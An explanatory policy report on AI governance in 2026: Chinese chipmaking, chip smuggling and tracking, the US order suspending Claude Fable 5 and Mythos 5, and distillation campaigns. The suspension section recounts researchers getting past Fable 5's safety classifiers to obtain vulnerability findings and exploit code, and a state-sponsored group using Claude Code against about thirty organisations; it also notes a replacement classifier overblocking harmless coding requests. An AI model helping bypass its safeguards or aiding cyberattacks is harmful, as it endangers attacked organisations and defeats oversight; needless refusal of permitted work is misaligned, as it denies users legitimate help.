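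China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked, can hire people who have done it before and has a government willing to pay. Low and colleagues also expect AI to help with software and experiments, and say this could matter a great deal as AI improves. But China's optics and materials companies have much less experience than ASML's suppliers did, and a single weak component can delay the whole machine.

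China will probably be able to expand its production of 7 nm-class AI chips without imported lithography machines sometime between 2030 and 2035. Large-scale production with its own EUV machines is more likely between 2035 and 2040, though there is a small chance it will start in the early 2030s. The memory constraint could ease sooner, perhaps by 2028, if CXMT's yields improve. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 70% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, up from 42% in 2025, but it expects a persistent gap in quality because China lacks EUV machines.

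Control over China's total supply of computing power may therefore outlast any fixed training threshold, but it will weaken gradually as Chinese chipmaking machines become available. The best early sign will be how many of them SMIC uses in regular production.

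## AI chips already sold: exports, smuggling and location tracking

A government that wants to control new AI chips can start with the handful of factories that make them. Once a chip leaves the factory, it may pass through a server maker, a reseller and a cloud company, and there is no single point at which to count it. Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power, so much of it is still easy to find. But the amount owned by others is growing fast, and smuggled chips probably supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Location tracking would help, but if only new chips had it, a large stock of older chips would remain untracked for years.

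### How many chips there are and who owns them

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times in July 2026 that US companies as a whole owned about 80%. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

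These figures come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a typical margin of error of about 1.5-fold in either direction. The figures show who owns the chips rather than where they are, and American companies build many data centres abroad. A significant minority of chips belongs to "other" owners, for whom Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no full breakdown.

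Barnett says a relatively small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI. However, Epoch AI's public list of large data centres covers less than half of the world's stock, so a government that wanted to locate the rest would need the owners' help.

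Barnett thinks new production is much easier to track than chips already sold. Smuggled chips may have no formal records. Governments might stockpile chips before an expected ban, or refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Determined governments could bring chips in a few hidden sites back under supervision, but he thinks wide dispersal might be impossible to reverse.

### A steady share of a growing total

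The largest owners can keep the same share of all chips while everyone else acquires enough for a serious training run. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have steadily provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, so sales to its other customers have grown roughly in line with the total. That revenue rose from $47.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2024 to $115.3 billion in the next, and Epoch AI records $131.4 billion for just the nine months to October 2025.

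The half that went to everyone else therefore grew from about $24 billion to $58 billion, and then to $66 billion in nine months. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If a chip and its networking cost $40,000 (an assumed round number), 100,000 of them cost $4 billion. The smaller customers bought enough for about six clusters of that size in the first year and about sixteen in the last nine months, though a measure of market concentration would have shown almost no change.

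Many of these customers are cloud companies with large, visible data centres, so their chips may not be hard to find. But a tracking system that covered 95% of today's stock would still miss about a million H100-equivalents, ten times what Barnett's upper figure requires.

The same thing has happened in China. Its companies had about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times article as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Their share of the world total fell over the same period.

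### Selling the H200 to China

US policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly, and each delivery adds to the number of chips there that the US can't take back. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that controlled sales of an older chip were meant to keep newer models unavailable to China while possibly slowing its push for independence in chips.

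In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) told officials to judge export license applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what its maker shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. The government also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

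Nvidia restarted H200 production for Chinese customers in March, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the buyers held back after guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government wants them to use Chinese chips and reportedly fears hidden vulnerabilities in chips that have passed through the United States. Testimony in July still described exports as "minimal".

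Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them.

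An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have roughly half as much computing power as Chinese companies owned in total at the end of 2025. For most of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep H200s out of China. If it let them in, China's total computing power could grow by about half in a few weeks.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

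Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. If the figure of 1.16 million acquired openly by Chinese companies is right, the smuggled share would be 20% at the low estimate and 58% at the high one.

Trade records offer some evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap isn't proof, because trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods.

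US prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, they indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that one of them was a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have handled transactions above $100 million each. The charges are allegations, and the cases provide little evidence of how much smuggling goes undetected.

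Even the high estimate of smuggled chips is only about 8% of the world's stock, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American ones. Smuggling could still matter for a single project, because the median estimate is more than six times the 100,000 chips in Barnett's upper figure for a frontier training run. But the smuggled chips probably have many different owners, who would have to pool them.

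### Using chips without owning them

A company can also rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Chinese companies can likewise rent chips abroad that they could not lawfully import.

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an estimate that China has access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in total, including smuggled and rented chips. A second estimate, based on what Chinese AI services would need, came to 2.8 million, but its author says it involved a lot of guesswork. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

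Until November 2026, US export rules mostly did not restrict the sale of computing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that such sales fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The bureau's new rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. It equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

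The rule also covers chips already installed. A foreign data centre that later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company needs authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Providers that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly.

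The limit still allows a substantial training run. 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is about five times the compute used for Covenant-72B, the large model trained over the internet that was described earlier, and about a quarter of the EU's threshold.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. Enforcement will depend on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers. The rule treats a data centre's refusal to provide this information as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

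### How a registry and location checks would work

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and site, and owners would update it whenever a chip moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with factory records, owners' declarations and inspections. Someone then has to check that the chips are still at their recorded sites.

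Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin immediately, but only where owners and governments let inspectors in.

The alternative is for the chip to prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light,

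distance ≤ (speed of light × response time) / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's position.

The weak point is the key, because someone who extracted it could have another device answer from the approved location. Scher and Thiergart think that chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method, and that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, unplugged or smuggled.

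Some Nvidia chips already have one component useful for location tracking, a protected area that runs only approved code, but whether a full tracking system is ready is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed Foster's account.

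### The Chip Security Act and objections to tracking

The Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department a year from enactment to start requiring exported advanced chips to have a security mechanism that could reveal whether someone had diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. In November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December.

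The bill is milder than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests, because the department could accept inspections or statements from companies instead of location signals. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't compel companies to install tracking or remote shut-off, and that the department could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be random because owners could prepare for "periodic" ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound.

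A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, has passed the Senate and would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected as a result of their information. It could work without new hardware and would apply to chips already sold.

Critics object to tracking on grounds of security, sales and privacy. Any remote function in a chip gives attackers something to target, and Beijing already suspects American chips of hidden vulnerabilities. These concerns are stronger arguments against a remote off-switch than against a system that only answers location checks. Inspections threaten privacy more than location signals do, because signals can reveal a chip's general area without showing what a company is computing. Governments may still refuse any tracking of chips at military sites.

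Buyers could also turn to other suppliers. Few could do so on a large scale now, because Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet demand at home. This objection will become more serious as Chinese production grows, especially in countries where buyers can choose between American and Chinese chips.

### Why new chips cover the stock slowly

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act in December 2026 and every new chip has a location system from the end of 2027, the chips made before then will not have the new system. The New York Times article reports that the number of AI chips is expected to double about every nine months. If computing power grows at the same rate, those earlier chips will total about 127 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, up from 20 million at the end of 2025.

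Suppose also that owners retire a fifth of the older chips each year. The true rate is uncertain, because Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years. The table shows what happens if the total keeps doubling every nine months, and what happens if it stops growing and owners only replace the chips they retire.

| Years after new chips get the system | H100-equivalents without it | Share covered if doubling continues | Share covered if growth stops |
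|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 million | 68% | 20% |
| 2 | 81 million | 90% | 36% |
| 3 | 65 million | 97% | 49% |
| 5 | 42 million | over 99% | 67% |

Rapid growth raises the covered share quickly but doesn't remove any old chips. After five years, the chips without the system would still have twice as much computing power as all the world's AI chips had at the end of 2025. They would be slow and expensive to run by then, so many owners might scrap them sooner, but an owner who wanted to avoid tracking would have a reason to keep them.

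More ambitious hardware would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that devices to measure how much computing a chip does would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

Governments can cover older chips sooner by other means. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor alongside existing chips, and a registry backed by inspections needs no new hardware. Both require the owner's cooperation or a government able to compel it, so they would work best for the large companies that already own most existing chips. Smuggled chips would remain the hardest to cover, because their owners have good reason not to register them.

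## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A government may only need to contact one company to control a closed AI model, whereas controlling AI chips requires tracking millions of them across many owners. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that night Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Fable 5 returned after 19 days. The order's legal basis was doubtful. Usage data from the following weeks show little sign that it drove customers to Chinese models.

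### From voluntary testing to a licence requirement

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the scheme covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

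Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week into those 60 days. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, like Mythos Preview before it, went only to selected partners. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack.

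Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes its terms. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any "foreign person" anywhere in the world use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

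Lutnick's letter gave no reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners.

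A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

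Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organisations, and in July it was still limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review. By then no licence requirement applied to it. Access remained restricted because of Anthropic's own cautious release policy and its continuing talks with the government about who else should have access.

### The legal basis and what the government never published

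Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The department had already used such a letter in April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China, and the only public record was Nvidia's report to investors.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that the Anthropic letter cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreigners, regardless of their country or purpose.

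It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, so long as the user received no technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce could cite distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers, to argue that access is an export. But the regulations don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

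Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government dropped the licence requirement a week later, which makes a ruling on the question less likely.

Commerce did have a published rule on model weights, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but by July 2026 it had only stopped enforcing it, and the text was still in the regulations, according to National Law Review. The rule covered the weights themselves, so it would not have settled whether Commerce could regulate access to models.

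The public learned the wording of the 12 June letter from Bloomberg, which published it four days later. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that no other department had to approve the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

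### Why one letter was enough

Anthropic held the weights and had not published them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable 5 through their cloud services, but Anthropic could withdraw the model from those services. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that people all over the world use such models while the weights stay in the United States. Customers abroad therefore had no copies to return, and the government had no shipments to intercept.

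A letter ordering a suspension would not have stopped people from using an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 17 June. If Beijing had ordered Z.ai to withdraw the model a week later, the company could have shut down only its own service.

The order was effective but imprecise. It applied to foreigners, but it also shut out Americans because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its customers' identities in advance could comply with a similar order while shutting out fewer Americans, though its customers would lose some privacy.

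### How few developers there are

Customers who lost Fable 5 had few comparable models to turn to. By one count, American and Chinese organisations made all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models, National Law Review reports. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives four examples of general-purpose frontier systems, made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. All four companies are American, so the US government could send any of them a similar order by letter.

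The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Ownership of AI chips is also becoming more concentrated, as the previous section showed. But the largest owners include cloud providers that rent chips to others, so ownership is a poor guide to how much computing power each developer has.

The order also doesn't show that fewer companies can now reach the frontier, and weak evidence suggests that the group of companies near it isn't shrinking. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Two assessments of different models are too few to establish a trend.

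### Whether the security risk justified the order

The case for the order rests partly on Anthropic's own claim, in its launch post, that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards, so a bypass of those safeguards that worked broadly would have given the same capabilities to anyone with an account. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already built a scaffold around Claude Code in 2025 and used it against about thirty organisations, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

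Mayer Brown doubts the order's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave Commerce some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. The government could also reverse a suspension within days but could not undo a successful cyberattack, which is a reasonable argument for pausing access while officials find out how serious a bypass is.

This bypass seems to have been minor. Anthropic tested other models, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used models that Commerce did not restrict.

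The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two.

The government also gained commitments from Anthropic through the order. Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on the release of future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Some of these commitments extended work Anthropic was already doing, so they were not entirely a result of the order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has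 "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. That warning makes the executive order's voluntary scheme less voluntary than its text suggests. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

### Secrecy, delay and dependence

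In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, similarly objected to governing through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

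Secrecy also made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that this led some to suspect that the government was singling the company out. Publishing the reasons for the order might have settled whether it was. Officials could have described the threat and what Anthropic had to fix without revealing the technique.

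The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), objects that delay is costly because developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. If that period lasted six months, a 19-day suspension would take up about a tenth of it. Ball adds that investors are funding vast data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI worldwide.

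The 19-day suspension probably cost Anthropic less than a tenth of Fable 5's premium, because many users moved to its older Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing how often projects accepted code from Fable 5 users and from a control group. It found no gain in completed work from the higher-scoring model. This suggests the suspension did programmers little short-term harm, though it is weak evidence about other customers. Ball's argument is stronger against repeated or open-ended restrictions.

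The first letter had made no exception for allies, and allied governments worried about depending on a service that Washington could withdraw. At a G7 summit lunch in June with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. He said this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products.

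### Whether using the leverage drives customers away

Macron's warning fits Farrell and Newman's work on economic power between states, described in the first section. Woodward and Rogoyski apply that work to the June order and conclude that coercion encourages customers to leave, and that repeating it makes them leave faster. Their best example is satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and later kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite being a US ally, Russia revived its own system, and China built another.

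If customers leave for open-weight models, the government also loses the reports of suspicious use that a company like Anthropic can give it.

The quickest way to look for an exodus is through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, gives weekly shares of the text that users sent to models there. The second row of this table is the sum of its figures for five Chinese companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent).

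| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The post argues that GLM took Anthropic's customers, but the combined Chinese share barely moved. GLM's gains coincided with losses at DeepSeek and other Chinese companies as well as at Anthropic. The post records GLM's share as zero before 16 June, although its daily figures imply 1 to 2%. Correcting this would slightly raise the Chinese share before the order and make an exodus look even less likely. Anthropic's traffic fell about 5% from the week of Fable 5's release to the end of June but was still higher than in the week before the release.

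The timing also suggests that GLM-5.2 itself caused the rise in GLM traffic. In the three days after the order, GLM models handled between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, less than their earlier average of about 63 billion. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the next day, when it published the weights. The suspension may still have made people more willing to try the new model.

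Chinese models were already popular on OpenRouter before the order. Asplund writes in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from a small share of usage there to more than half in the months since March. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models of the previous week were all Chinese.

Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5. Its price advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller than the listed prices implied, because it used about 42,000 tokens on a task that took GPT-5.5 only 16,000. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that some American firms moved work to Chinese models to save money, while use of closed models continued to grow.

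Anthropic lost less business to cheap models than its share of tokens suggests. In August, after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but received roughly half of all spending there, according to Fortune (2026). Many customers were still willing to pay far more for its models.

OpenRouter is a limited test, however, because it doesn't show the large companies and governments that buy directly from developers and take much longer to change suppliers. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few customers had built anything important on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year could provoke a much stronger reaction.

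Governments that want to stop relying on US frontier models have few alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can control where and how they run a model but cannot afford to train one at the leaders' pace. Many national AI projects already build on American or Chinese open-weight models. If the US used its leverage repeatedly, the first customers to leave would therefore probably be those who can manage with a slightly older model. Those who need the newest capabilities would stay longer, unless another country's developers caught up.

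## Distillation: training a model on a competitor's outputs

The Commerce Department's letter cut off access to Fable 5, but other developers can still train their models on the answers customers had already received. American companies accuse Chinese competitors of this kind of distillation on a huge scale. Without it, those competitors would probably need several times as much computing power, but distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they have kept up.

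### How distillation works

The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer works in four steps:

1. It collects many questions that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards the wrong or badly written answers.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.

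In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next word | question, earlier words of the answer)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the word the teacher actually wrote. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. A customer who buys access to a model usually sees only the words it finally chose, so each answer carries less information.

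*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples. A teacher model can also grade the student model's own attempts, and those scores can be used for reinforcement learning.

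Distillation takes little compute or money because the student's developer doesn't have to repeat the experiments that produced the teacher's skill. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in nine days at full speed. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000. But somebody must first pretrain a capable student, and that takes far more compute.

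### What transfers poorly

Smaller models learn less from distillation. Epoch AI compares R1 with four Qwen models distilled from it. The tests are two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and the easier MATH) and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score 25%. Each size is the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
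|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on the other two tests. Distilled models also tend to recall fewer facts, and some do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted but worse elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

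Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. This loss matters most for distilled models that stay closed, because anyone can remove the safety training from a model whose weights are published.

### The accusations and the replies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

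| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. This switch is strong evidence of deliberate collection if Anthropic identified the customer correctly, but it doesn't show how much the answers improved MiniMax's model.

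OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs despite its access restrictions, according to Just Security. None of the three companies Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In September it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* describes an earlier letter to senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million from April to June. A surge in July cannot explain the difference, because Alibaba's traffic peaked at just under 3 million exchanges a day, or at most 93 million for the month. Anthropic must have counted different activity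 or found more of it later.

The US government went furthest. In September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "core" of their AI strategy. Some details in the document they published, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later updates, but the document does not mention them.

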